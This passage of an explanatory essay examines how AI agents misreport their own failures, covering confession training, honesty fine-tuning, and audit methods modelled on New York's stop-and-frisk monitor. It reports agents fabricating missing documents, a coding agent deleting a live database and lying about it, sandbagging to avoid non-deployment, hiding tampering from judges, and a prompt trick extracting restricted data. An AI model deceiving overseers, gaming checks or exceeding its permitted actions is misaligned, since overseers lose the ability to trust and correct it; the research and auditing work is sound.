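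Other agents have conceded errors under questioning. Yang, He and colleagues classified 339 claims, all from conversations in which a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem. They deliberately chose conversations that contained an admission, so the claims can't be used to estimate how often a challenge fails to produce one. In Xu and colleagues' study, agents correctly answered 93.6% of specific questions about their own work, but they had no apparent reason to hide the answers.

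Direct questions therefore seem to recover much of what agents leave out, including, at least once, something an agent had deliberately hidden. But someone has to know what to ask. The project lead's questions were close to what the agent was hiding. A developer who believed the agent had only ever touched staging would have no reason to ask about live customers.

A short form at the end of every session would ask the same questions whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The questions need to be specific, such as "Did you change any live data?", because a vague one, such as "Is there anything else to report?", would make it easier for the agent to leave out a deletion.

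There is some direct evidence that giving agents a place to report failure helps. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist, and recorded whether they admitted being stuck. The 11 models, which are now old, often carried on as though nothing had happened. When the document did not exist, they fabricated it in 45% of cases on average.

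Guo and colleagues then added a tool solely for reporting failure. When the file reader was broken, the agent failed to report the problem in 25% of cases, down from 92.5% without the reporting tool. The reporting tool helped much less when the agent could open the file but it lacked the necessary information (90% to 67.5%), or when the download tool was missing and the task had further steps (97.5% to 87.5%).

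A broken file reader is easy to recognise, but with an irrelevant file the agent has to judge that it can't answer. The agents may have failed to make that judgement, or they may have made it and preferred to finish the task. Asking them afterwards whether the file had contained the answer would help to distinguish these explanations. An agent that said no would have known that it was stuck, while one that said yes could have been mistaken or could have been repeating a claim it knew was false.

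## Training models to report their own failures

Direct questions help only if the agent answers truthfully. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database and then lied about it when the user asked (Li, Phuong and Tan, *Spilling the Beans*, 2025).

Sometimes a better prompt is enough. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools had failed without clearly signalling it. Depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. Adding a sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut this rate roughly tenfold. But in *Trilemma* (2026), where agents wrote messages for employees whose goals conflicted with telling the truth, a short instruction to be honest did not solve the problem. Knowing how to report a broken tool may be all an agent needs when a tool fails, but it may need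 different training if it has something to gain from a falsehood.

### How a confession works

OpenAI's approach is to train the model to write a confession, a second output that says whether its first output broke its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and gradually shifts towards outputs that score well. It works as follows:

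1. The model answers a user's request and receives a reward for the answer, based on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
3. The model writes a report in three parts: the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, an analysis of whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
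4. A separate judge, which is also a model, scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis accurate and the uncertainties covered.
5. The training applies this score only to the confession. Nothing the model confesses can raise or lower its reward for the answer.

In the deleted-table case, the agent should list the request to clear the test data and the restriction to staging in the first part of its confession. In the second part, it should admit that it broke that restriction at 14:07. In the third, it could mention that it had not checked which database it was using.

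A confession covers broken instructions, while an incident report covers consequential actions. If the developer had told the agent to empty the live table, the agent would have had nothing to confess, but the deletion would have been hard to undo, so it would still need a report. But the system can request a confession after every answer, so the agent never has to decide whether to file one.

The judge does not need to be told in advance whether the answer broke a rule, so OpenAI can train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as on specially built traps. The judge also is not given the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, said in the online discussion of their work that giving the judge this reasoning had not helped much, and that they wanted confessions to remain useful if models' reasoning became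 harder to read.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. But OpenAI found that confessions still worked when GPT-5 Thinking answered without any chain of thought.

### What the 4.4% figure means

OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This could easily be mistaken for the share of violations that the model hides. It is actually the share of all answers in which the model both broke its instructions and failed to admit it:

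False-negative figure = share of answers with a violation × share of those violations not confessed

According to *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, the model confessed to bad behaviour about 74% of the time on average. The second factor, the rate at which it failed to confess, is therefore about 26%, much higher than 4.4%. If the model broke instructions in 17% of answers, multiplying the two factors would give 0.17 × 0.26, or about 4.4%. The 17% is only an illustration, because the tests had different violation rates and OpenAI averaged across them.

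The table compares this example with a hypothetical model that breaks fewer rules but hides more of its violations. The last row uses OpenAI's five hallucination tests, in which the model could make up facts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives the results.

| Per 1,000 answers | Violations | Confessed | Not confessed | False-negative figure | Share of violations not confessed |
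|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 170 | 126 | 44 | 4.4% | 26% |
| Invented model | 50 | 25 | 25 | 2.5% | 50% |
| Hallucination tests | 421 | 392 | 29 | 2.9% | 7% |

The invented model has the lowest false-negative figure but the least reliable confessions. A company needs the last column to judge whether it can rely on its agents' reports.

In the hallucination tests, the model also made false confessions. It confessed to a hallucination in about a fifth of the answers that had none, or 11% of all answers. If a company ran a million sessions a day, with violations in 1% of them and false confessions in a fifth of the rest, it would receive about 200,000 false confessions a day and at most 10,000 true ones. The false confession rate may be much lower for actions such as deleting a table, which are easier to recognise than a wrong fact. But a confession would still need checking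 before anyone acted on it.

### When honesty earns the higher reward

A model that learns to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge for both. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths.

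As training continued, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the word limits, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had failed.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how confessing can earn a model more reward than lying. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it earns more reward by cheating. If the judge of its confession is equally easy to trick, a false denial also succeeds 50% of the time. But the model can instead point to the exact line where it cheated, which the judge can check without solving the task. If the judge accepts this true admission more than 50% of the time, the model earns more for confessing than for denying that it cheated.

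Let *q* be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and *p* the chance that it accepts a confession that hides the violation. If both earn the same reward when accepted and nothing when rejected, a true admission has the higher expected reward when *q* is greater than *p*.

Word counts are an easy case because anyone can check an admission by counting the words. OpenAI also did not repeat the experiment without training the confessions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that training.

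A reader of Barak and colleagues' post described a case where the condition fails. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model confessed to a few minor faults and left out the tampering, the judge would accept the confession 99.9% of the time. If it explained the tampering, there would be a 5% chance that the judge misunderstood and marked the confession as inaccurate. The model would therefore get more reward by leaving the tampering out.

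Barak and colleagues replied that they were exploring judges with more computing power than the model they assess, and adding a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering. In the reader's example, the penalty alone would have to exceed 49 times the normal reward, because the judge would so rarely impose it. A better judge would help more, because if it noticed the tampering 6% of the time, silence would succeed only 94% of the time and honesty would earn more reward on average, even without a penalty.

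The reader suggested a bonus that depends on how serious the admitted violation is. A bonus of just over 5% of the normal reward would be enough here, because the model would collect it 95% of the time. But if the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about four times the normal reward. A bonus that large could teach the model to invent serious violations, especially if the judge had trouble telling real ones from false ones.

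### Keeping the reward for cheating

A drawback of the method is that a model can cheat, keep the reward for cheating, and earn another for admitting it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge this and compare confessing to calling an anonymous tip line, where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained from the offence.

They let the model keep the first reward because taking it away would give the model a reason to lie. Suppose a successful cheat earns one point, an accepted confession earns another, and the judge always accepts a true admission.

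| | Model admits cheating | Denial, judge believes it | Denial, judge sees through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission or exposure costs the first point | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rewards are separate | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Under the first rule, a model benefits from lying whenever the judge believes more than half of the denials, but under the second, a denial can at best match an honest admission. Similar reasoning underlies laws that give immunity to people who report their own violations.

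The second reward should not encourage the model to cheat so that it has something to confess, because a model that followed its instructions can earn the same reward by accurately reporting that it did. The training also never applies the confession's score to the answer. But the same model writes the answer and the confession, so training on confessions might still affect its answers in unintended ways.

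The objection is otherwise right that a model still learns to cheat if the judge of its answers fails to spot the cheating. OpenAI accepts that confessions do not prevent bad behaviour and presents them as a way to find it. Developers could use confessions to find and repair the training tasks that reward cheating. They would have to avoid marking down an answer because of its confession, since that would bring back the incentive to hide cheating.

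### More thorough or more honest

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. A second model sorted the confessions by whether the first had reported the bad behaviour as a failure to follow an instruction, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed doubt about it, left it out or denied it. After training, the first model was significantly more likely to describe its bad behaviour as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it usually described this correctly already.

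That would make a supervisor's work easier, but the model may not have become more honest. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke bad answers, not to give the model a reason to lie about them afterwards. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training, and an analysis of its faulty confessions found none that intentionally left something out. The training may mostly have taught it to check its work more thoroughly.

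Results on one test got worse after training. The test prompt included a warning that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to underperform on purpose. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold. An incident report with this flaw could describe a deletion accurately but have an almost useless cause field.

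*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes conditions that would test honesty better. It examines 467 episodes in which coding agents from five models cheated on tasks where a test conflicted with the written specification. The agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of the episodes. It disclosed the conflict at least partly in 55%, often in neutral terms such as a "compatibility value", and recognised but did not disclose it in 34%. If confession training raised the disclosure rate in cases like these, thoroughness would be a much less likely explanation for the increase.

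### Practising on small mistakes

Li and colleagues began by giving GPT-4.1 ordinary tasks along with a second goal that they told it to keep secret. For example, while planning a day trip, it had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. When they asked afterwards whether it had a hidden goal, the model always lied and said no.

They then trained the model on 385 school-level questions, each used twice, once with the model giving the right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the 770 examples involved tools or secret goals.

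The effect carried over surprisingly well, with the F1 score for detecting hidden goals rising from 0 to 0.98. This score combines the share of hidden goals caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 when both are perfect. Under further questioning, the model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden goal, depending on the task, up from none. It still pursued the hidden goals as often as before, so the training changed only what it admitted.

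The model may have learned disobedience as well as honesty, because admitting the goal meant breaking the instruction to keep it secret. In a separate test where a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's, it followed the developer in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience was the main cause of the admissions, but they call for tests in which honesty doesn't require breaking an instruction. The trained model also described what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded, but an incident report has to record what happened.

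Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only to admit them. The model recovered none of the details on any task. One explanation is that GPT-4.1 already answered such questions honestly, so this training had nothing to correct. Training the model to give wrong answers, as in the original setup, had made it less reliable at admitting them, so the honesty training could improve it.

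*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a paper from Anthropic, reports similar results. Training models on honest self-reports in situations where they would otherwise have been dishonest raised their average honesty rate in five new settings from 27% to 52%. In three of those settings, the researchers had deliberately trained the models to lie. More general honesty training raised the rate to 65%.

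A developer who wants honest incident reports should therefore train on the kinds of incidents that agents misreport. Thousands of examples in which an agent readily admits a harmless typing error would probably achieve little.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to call its answers false, which was correct, removed most of the benefit because the model believed those answers. Training it to stand by them restored much of the benefit. This is a problem for developers who correct agents' reports against the log and train on the results. If the agent never realised that it had emptied the live table, the corrected report would teach it to say something it had no reason to believe. Developers could reduce the problem by showing the agent the evidence before asking for the report.

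Results also depend on how the questions are asked. Li and colleagues got the best results by starting with multiple-choice questions and then asking for details. Questions about harm worked worst, partly because some of the hidden goals were not obviously harmful. This is another reason for an incident form to ask about specific acts instead of harm in general.

### Whether a separate channel helps

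OpenAI hopes that a model will treat the confession as a separate place where only honesty counts. Anthropic tried something similar with a specially marked block of text, in which it trained models only to be honest. The models still lied in the block about the same things they had learned to lie about elsewhere. No version Anthropic tried worked better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking it to use the block.

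This weakens the case for a separate channel but isn't conclusive. OpenAI trained a more capable model with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, and in the word-count experiment the confessions improved while the answers got worse. A useful next test would be to request the same confession in an ordinary follow-up question and check whether the model is less honest.

Training can also improve ordinary final messages. OpenAI's system card reports that in coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention it. The card attributes the difference to improvements throughout Astra's training, so these figures don't show what confession training would add.

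Results that Anthropic published in August 2026 also give some reason for caution about fine-tuning. On new kinds of lies, models trained to detect lies by answering questions such as "did you lie?" barely beat models that were only prompted to do the same, and larger prompted models often did better. The trained models may have learned features specific to the lies in their training data.

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately induced the dishonesty. Marks, Nanda and colleagues (2026) instead studied Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they contain the correct information. Researchers can use these models to test honesty training on falsehoods that result from a commercial developer's own training.

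### Long runs, unnoticed harm and real stakes

OpenAI's confessions describe a model's last answer, whereas an agent may work for hours and take hundreds of actions. Li and colleagues' tasks lasted 20 to 150 turns, but the secret goal stayed in the model's instructions throughout, so the tasks never required recalling an incident from early in the run.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff tried out a model built for long runs, it failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though training improved this. A confession starts with a list of instructions, so an agent that has forgotten one could also leave out any violation of it. The software could prevent this by keeping the original instructions and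 inserting them into the form.

Harm that the agent didn't detect is harder to deal with. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. The agent that deleted the table did not detect its mistake until 14:09.

Requiring a check before the confession can help. A small reproduction of OpenAI's work also tested models without confession training, and prompting them to number every word first eliminated most of their false claims about word counts. A form for agents could similarly require them to look up the database name and row counts before answering. This would catch only the kinds of harm someone had thought to check for, and would come too late to prevent the deletion. Some researchers are also training agents to flag covert misconduct as it happens.

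An agent can also stop recognizing something it once knew. *Trilemma* found 20 agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false. Before sending the claim, 18 of them argued away their doubt, and 12 of those came to treat the claim as true. Honesty training that teaches a model to report what it believes might not help an agent that has convinced itself a false claim is true.

The last untested condition is a report with real consequences. OpenAI did not penalize the model for admitting failures during training. In a company, an admission might lead someone to stop the task, undo the agent's work or replace the model. An agent that has learned to finish its tasks might not admit a failure if doing so would keep it from finishing.

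The small reproduction, which used the open model Qwen3-8B, tested a mild version of this. Some prompts warned the model that failed answers would be rejected and counted against its score. Its confessions still became more honest with training. But when the prompt ordered it to claim full compliance regardless of what had happened, it confessed honestly in only about 3% of the cases where it had failed. The warnings were only text, and the model may not have treated them as real. A stronger test would let an agent see that its reports interrupt its work, then measure whether it keeps filing them.

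Agents may also be able to tell whether they are in training. Barak and colleagues hope to make honesty in confessions a reflex that the model cannot switch off. They acknowledge that a model might get around this by adding misleading material to its own context before the confession, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent that.

Outsiders could also exploit a model's habit of confessing. A reader of the post by Barak and colleagues described getting more than 20 models to reveal restricted information by telling them to write it in a field that the user supposedly could not see. Barak and colleagues replied that a deployed model would have to accept confession requests only from the system message, and that the model could confess to withholding information without repeating that information. An incident form would need the same protections, because an agent reporting a data leak could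 otherwise leak the data again.

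## Checking reports against an independent record

Training may make an agent's reports more honest, but a company can find out whether it has only by comparing some of them with a record of what the agent did. In New York, a court-appointed monitor carries out an unusually well-documented comparison of this kind, covering police street stops rather than use of force.

### How New York's monitor looks for missing reports

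In 2013 a federal court ruled that New York's police were stopping and frisking people unconstitutionally. It ordered officers to complete a report for every Terry stop, an encounter in which the person is not free to leave. It also appointed an independent monitor, now the lawyer Mylan Denerstein.

New York sorts street encounters into levels. At Level 1, an officer asks for information. At Level 2, the officer suspects criminal activity, but the person can still walk away. Level 3 is a stop and requires a stop report. Officers choose the level themselves when they label their body-camera videos, so a stop mislabeled as Level 2 appears not to need a report.

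Denerstein (2024), in *Twenty-Second Report of the Independent Monitor*, explains how the monitor's team looks for these cases:

1. Each quarter, the team picks a random 10% of police shifts and gets a list of the videos that officers labelled as investigative encounters.
2. From that list it randomly draws 50 videos labelled Level 1, 100 labelled Level 2, 25 labelled Level 3 and 50 with no level.
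3. Reviewers watch each video and decide whether it seems to show a stop. They do not look at dispatch records or the officers' other paperwork.
4. The team sends the possible stops to the police department, which gives its own view and looks for the stop reports.
5. The team makes the final decision on whether a stop took place and whether a report exists.

The fourth step, which lets the department correct mistakes, changes the results. In 2023 the team began with 159 possible stops and confirmed 125 after hearing from the department, which agreed with more than 90% of those 125.

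| Officer's label, 2023 | All videos | Videos sampled | Stops found | Stops with a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3,923,556 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 19,767 | 400 | 52 | 9 |
| Level 3 | 27,985 | 100 | 64 | 62 |
| No level | 756,328 | 200 | 7 | 2 |

Officers reported 97% of the stops they labelled as stops, but only 17% of the stops they labelled Level 2. Denerstein suggests that in the Level 2 cases, officers may have wrongly believed that the person was free to go, or may have picked the lower level to avoid filling out the form.

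### Reweighting the sample

In the whole 2023 sample, 74 of 125 stops (59%) had a report. This percentage is not an estimate of the citywide rate, because the team watched about one in 50 Level 2 videos but only one in 20,000 Level 1 videos.

In a hypothetical city, officers correctly label 20,000 stops and report 95% of them. They also record 100,000 minor encounters, but 3,000 of these (3%) are really stops, and the officers report none of those 3,000. The city therefore has 23,000 stops, and 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 of them (17%) have no report, compared with 5% of the correctly labeled stops.

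Suppose an auditor watches 1,000 videos from each group and finds 1,000 stops in the first, 50 of them unreported, and 30 stops in the second, all unreported. In this sample, 80 of the 1,030 stops, or 8%, are unreported, which is less than half the true rate. The sample understates the rate because minor encounters are five times as common as labelled stops but make up only half of the videos.

To correct for this, the auditor multiplies each result by the number of events that one sampled video stands for. That number is 20 for the labelled stops and 100 for the minor encounters:

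Missing reports = (50 × 20) + (30 × 100) = 4,000

All stops = (1,000 × 20) + (30 × 100) = 23,000

A different sample from the same city can err in the other direction.

| Videos watched | Stops found | No report | Gap before reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled stops and 1,000 minor encounters | 1,030 | 80 | 8% |
| 100 labelled stops and 4,000 minor encounters | 220 | 125 | 57% |
| Everything | 23,000 | 4,000 | 17% |

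New York's sample overstates the share of stops with no report, mainly because the team deliberately watches so many Level 2 videos, where missing reports are most common. For 2025, the NYPD Monitor found no report for 26% of the stops in the sample. After reweighting, the estimate was 18%, or more than 5,500 stops.

Reweighting, which gives better estimates, also changes the trend. The share of sampled stops with a report fell from 69% in 2022 to 59% in 2023, and Denerstein warned at the time that the department seemed to be getting worse. But the reweighted rate was lowest in 2022, at 60%, so it did not fall in 2023. Between 2024 and 2025, the sample rate rose from 61% to 74%, while the reweighted rate stayed at 82%.

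The reweighted figures have their own weakness, because a few videos can change them greatly. The 2023 audit found two stops among 200 Level 1 videos, which is compatible with a true share of about 0.1% to 3.6%. Across 3.9 million videos, that range is 5,000 to 140,000 videos of stops.

Estimating stops from the number of videos adds more uncertainty, because several officers may film the same encounter. Denerstein assumed five officers at each encounter and roughly estimated 13,000 additional stops in 2023 among the Level 1 and unlabelled videos. Assuming two officers instead gives about 33,000.

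The monitor's 2025 estimate of 5,500 unreported stops is a revised figure, published in a corrected report on October 6, 2026. Two days later, *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026) still put the number at almost 10,000, as did the headline of Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Continues to Flout Oversight, Fails to Report Almost 10K Stops*. The higher number probably came from the uncorrected version. The finding that officers fail to report thousands of stops a year is much more certain than any particular total.

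An AI company could use the same method with fewer complications. It knows exactly how many sessions it ran, and each session normally has one log instead of five overlapping videos. It could divide sessions into those where an agent filed a report, those with a risky command but no report, and the rest. Like the Level 1 videos, the last group would be huge and almost entirely harmless, so the company would need a large sample from it before trusting a total.

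### What the sample leaves out

An audit can find only what is in the pool it samples. The monitor's pool originally contained only videos that officers had labelled as investigative encounters, so the audit could not find stops filed under other labels. The team has since added 100 videos a quarter from the "Crimes in Progress" category. It still cannot count stops where officers never switched on their cameras, and Denerstein knows of no practical way to do so.

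The police department's internal auditors left a larger gap by failing to audit stops by the citywide Community Response Team from March 2023 until March 2026, according to Queens Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds*. A reorganisation in September 2025 widened the gap by moving the borough teams into a citywide command that the routine audits did not cover. The monitor had found that officers in these teams made unlawful stops more often than patrol officers did, so leaving them out probably made the department look better.

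An AI company could easily do the same thing. If it launches a new agent product that writes its logs to a different system, the auditors may keep sampling from the old system without noticing. A simple safeguard is to compare the number of sessions in the audit pool with the number the company billed for or paid to run.

The unit of counting also matters. *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), by ISLG, a City University of New York institute, had judges review body-camera footage. In encounters that officers had labelled as stops, 23% of the people stopped had no report. The monitor's figure for 2022, the year of the footage, was about 3% of such stops. One likely reason for the difference is that ISLG counted people rather than encounters. If officers stop three friends and report only one of them, a count of people shows two missing reports, but a count of encounters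 can show none. Similarly, an agent that damages three database tables and reports one would pass an audit that only checks whether the session has a report.

### Why a supervisor's review is not an audit

Supervisors in New York already review officers' stops. Denerstein (2026), in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update*, compared the supervisors' conclusions for the first half of 2025 with those of three other groups.

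| Reviewer | Stops judged lawful | Frisks judged lawful | Searches judged lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-line supervisors | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Command executives | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Internal auditors | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Monitor | 89% | 73% | 73% |

The monitor judged 11% of the stops unlawful and the supervisors judged 1% unlawful, so the supervisors caught at most one in eleven of the stops the monitor objected to. Reviewers were generally stricter the further they were from the officer. A sergeant has reason to be lenient, since sergeants have to work with the same officers the next day and an unlawful stop reflects badly on their own team. An audit needs a reviewer without those ties and a record the officer did not write.

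Lawfulness is a matter of judgement, but some evidence suggests that the monitor was not too strict. In *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (Denerstein, 2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, 38% of the stops that the monitor judged lawful ended in an arrest, compared with 5% of those judged unlawful. One would expect this gap if the monitor were identifying stops with weak grounds, although a reviewer who knows that a stop led to an arrest may be more willing to approve it. The judges in ISLG's study also concluded that supervisors very rarely identified unconstitutional stops.

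By that quarter the gap had narrowed a little, with supervisors approving 98% of stops and the monitor 91%.

People inside an organisation can learn to audit it. The department's internal auditors at first approved far more stops, frisks and searches than the monitor did, but their judgements moved much closer to the monitor's after they worked with the monitor's team. The units they audit sometimes reject the results, however. Denerstein reports that in the first half of 2025 the auditors judged 305 stops unlawful, and the officers' own command rejected 29 of those findings. If a unit can overrule its auditors, its supervisors are again the ones deciding whether its stops were lawful.

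For an AI agent, the nearest thing to a first-line supervisor may be the user who wants the task finished or the team that sells the agent. Another copy of the same model would also be a poor auditor, because it has the same habits and might accept "I found a problem with the customer table" for the same reason the first copy wrote it. It would be better for the auditor to choose the sample, read the log before the report, and answer to someone outside the product team.

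An AI company can also test its auditors by taking sessions known to contain a consequential action, removing the report from some, substituting a softened one in others, and mixing them in with the rest. The share of altered sessions that the auditors catch directly measures how good they are. A police department would have to stage unlawful stops to run the same test.

### How many events to check

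Suppose a company audits a random share *q* of its sessions, and agents conceal *k* consequential actions, each in a different session. The auditor has a chance of 1 − *q* of missing any one of them, and therefore a chance of (1 − *q*)^*k* of missing them all. So:

Chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

| Concealed actions | Audit 2% of sessions | Audit 10% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
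| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |
| 150 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Auditing 2% of sessions can reveal a habit that many agents share, but it will probably miss a single disaster. If the agent that emptied the customer table filed no report, and no other agent ever did the same, the audit would have a 98% chance of missing the incident. But if a shared habit led agents to conceal something in one of every 10,000 sessions, a company with a million sessions a day would have 100 such cases a day, and the audit would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of them each day.

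Random sampling should therefore be only part of the system. The company can check every event in the most serious categories, such as a live database losing most of its rows, and randomly sample the rest.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every concealed action in the sampled sessions. If the auditor notices only half of them, a 2% audit works like a 1% audit, and the chance of catching at least one of 50 drops from 64% to about 40%. The formula also assumes that the actions are spread across sessions. If an agent hides all 50 in one session, the auditor has only a 2% chance of drawing that session and catching any of them. The company should draw the sample after the sessions have ended, so that an agent can't know which ones the auditor will check.

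Even if an audit finds no missing reports, some may be missing for actions it didn't check. If the auditor checks *n* randomly chosen reportable actions and finds a report for every one, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the omission rate is below roughly 3/*n*. This is because the chance of finding no omissions would be (1 − *p*)^*n* if the true omission rate were *p*, and that chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

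If an auditor checks 300 actions against the independent record and finds no omitted reports, the upper 95% confidence limit on the omission rate is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks with no omissions. If one of *n* checks finds an omission, the limit rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of reportable actions, not the number of sessions. If only one session in five contains a reportable action, 300 random sessions will yield about 60. Finding no omissions among those 60 puts the omission rate below 5%, not below the 1% an auditor would get by using the number of sessions.

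A company's growth also affects the two calculations differently. The precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of sessions checked, so 3,000 random checks give about the same precision at a company with a million sessions a day as at one with 100,000. But the chance of catching a particular event depends on the share of sessions checked, which is only 0.3% at the larger company.

### What software can check

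Auditing 2% of a million daily sessions means reading 20,000 logs a day. At five minutes each, that would occupy more than 200 people, so software will have to do most of the reading.

Some of the checking needs no judgement, so an ordinary program can do it. If the software that runs the agent keeps a list of triggering tool calls, the program can match the list against the forms and print any entries that don't match. It can also compare times and row counts. In the deleted-table case, the program would confirm that the agent restored 47,930 rows at 14:31 and calculate that 280 were still missing. But the company would need a person or a model to judge whether "some recent records may need a refresh" fairly describes the 280 missing customer records.

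FaithDetector, a tool that checks coding agents' reports for claims that the record does not support, reached a macro-F1 of 93%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful cases. This high score suggests that models can do much of this checking.

In a less encouraging comparison, a model acting as judge found 67% of an agent's claims supported, while a human found 36%. If the human was right, the judge accepted at least 31 of every 64 unsupported claims, or nearly half. This result may differ from the more encouraging one because the tools, claims and standards of proof differed. But the judge erred in the same direction as New York's supervisors, and such errors are easy to miss because they produce reassuring results. A company should have people recheck some of the reports that the software passes, as well as those it flags.

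#### Detecting unreported stops from speech

The NYPD Monitor's *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026) tested automated checking on the New York footage. The researchers transcribed the body-camera audio and trained machine-learning models to tell stops from lower-level encounters by the words people used. The models learned from cases that retired judges and the monitor's team had already classified. In each test, random guessing would have been right half the time.

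The models distinguished stops from lower-level encounters with 91.0% accuracy when officers had documented their encounters properly. Accuracy fell to 72.9% when the task was to distinguish genuine low-level encounters from unreported stops.

Differences in language may explain the drop. In properly documented stops, officers were more likely to mention the reason for the stop and to say whether the person was free to go. Unreported stops contained more pushback from civilians and more indirect talk about searching. An officer who knows that an encounter is a stop may both talk as if it is one and file the form, which would make documented stops easy to recognise. Similarly, a detector that performs well on incidents that AI agents reported may do much worse on those they left out, so the company should test it on unreported incidents.

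The researchers regard their results as a lower limit because more training data and better transcription should improve them. Their models are also far simpler than the language models a company could now use to read an agent's log.

Unreported stops may also be unlawful more often than reported ones. The NYPD Monitor's study found that unreported stops of Black and Hispanic people contained substantially more language typical of unlawful stops than reported stops did. The lawfulness figures from the monitor and the supervisors cover only reported stops, so they probably make policing in New York look more lawful than it is.

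### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if bad reports are rare. If 2% of reports are bad, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the bad reports and 95% of the sound ones, about 72% of its alarms will be false.

| Per 10,000 reports | Bad | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

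Of the 680 alarms, 490 (72%) are false. The detector wrongly flags few sound reports, but these outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1.

The share of alarms that are right depends on what counts as a bad report. Yang, He and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of coding agents' reports. If the same detector looked for any such claim, about 92% of its alarms would be right. Serious misreporting is much rarer, so most of the detector's alarms for it will be false.

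This may not be apparent from a headline score. This detector would have a macro-F1 of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of bad and sound reports, but about 70% on a set where 2% are bad. Before relying on a score such as FaithDetector's, a company should recalculate it for the mix of bad and sound reports its own agents file.

The alarms are still useful. They flag 190 of the 200 bad reports, so a person who reads only flagged reports will find a bad one about every four reports instead of every 50. But it is dangerous to treat an alarm as proof that a report is bad. If each alarm automatically lowered an agent's marks, most of the agents marked down would have reported truthfully.

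A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If an equally accurate detector examined the 680 flagged reports and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would flag about 180 of the bad reports and only 25 of the sound ones. Two copies of one model would not make independent mistakes, because a phrase or unusual tool that confuses the first will probably confuse the second too. A different model or a person would be a better second checker.

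The New York researchers suggest using their models to rank videos for human review instead of issuing verdicts. In the monitor's quarterly sample, the 25% of videos that the models rated most likely to be stops contained more than half of the stops that reviewers eventually identified. Verdicts would be much less useful. If 1% of Level 1 encounters are really stops, as in the 2023 sample, and a model correctly classifies 73% of stops and 73% of non-stops, fewer than three in 100 of the encounters it labels as stops would be stops.

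Ranked videos cannot replace a random sample, though. They contain more missing reports than usual by design, so the share of missing reports among them is a poor estimate of the citywide rate. An auditor who wants both to find missing reports and to measure how common they are should draw a ranked sample and a random one and analyze them separately, or record each event's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

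### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

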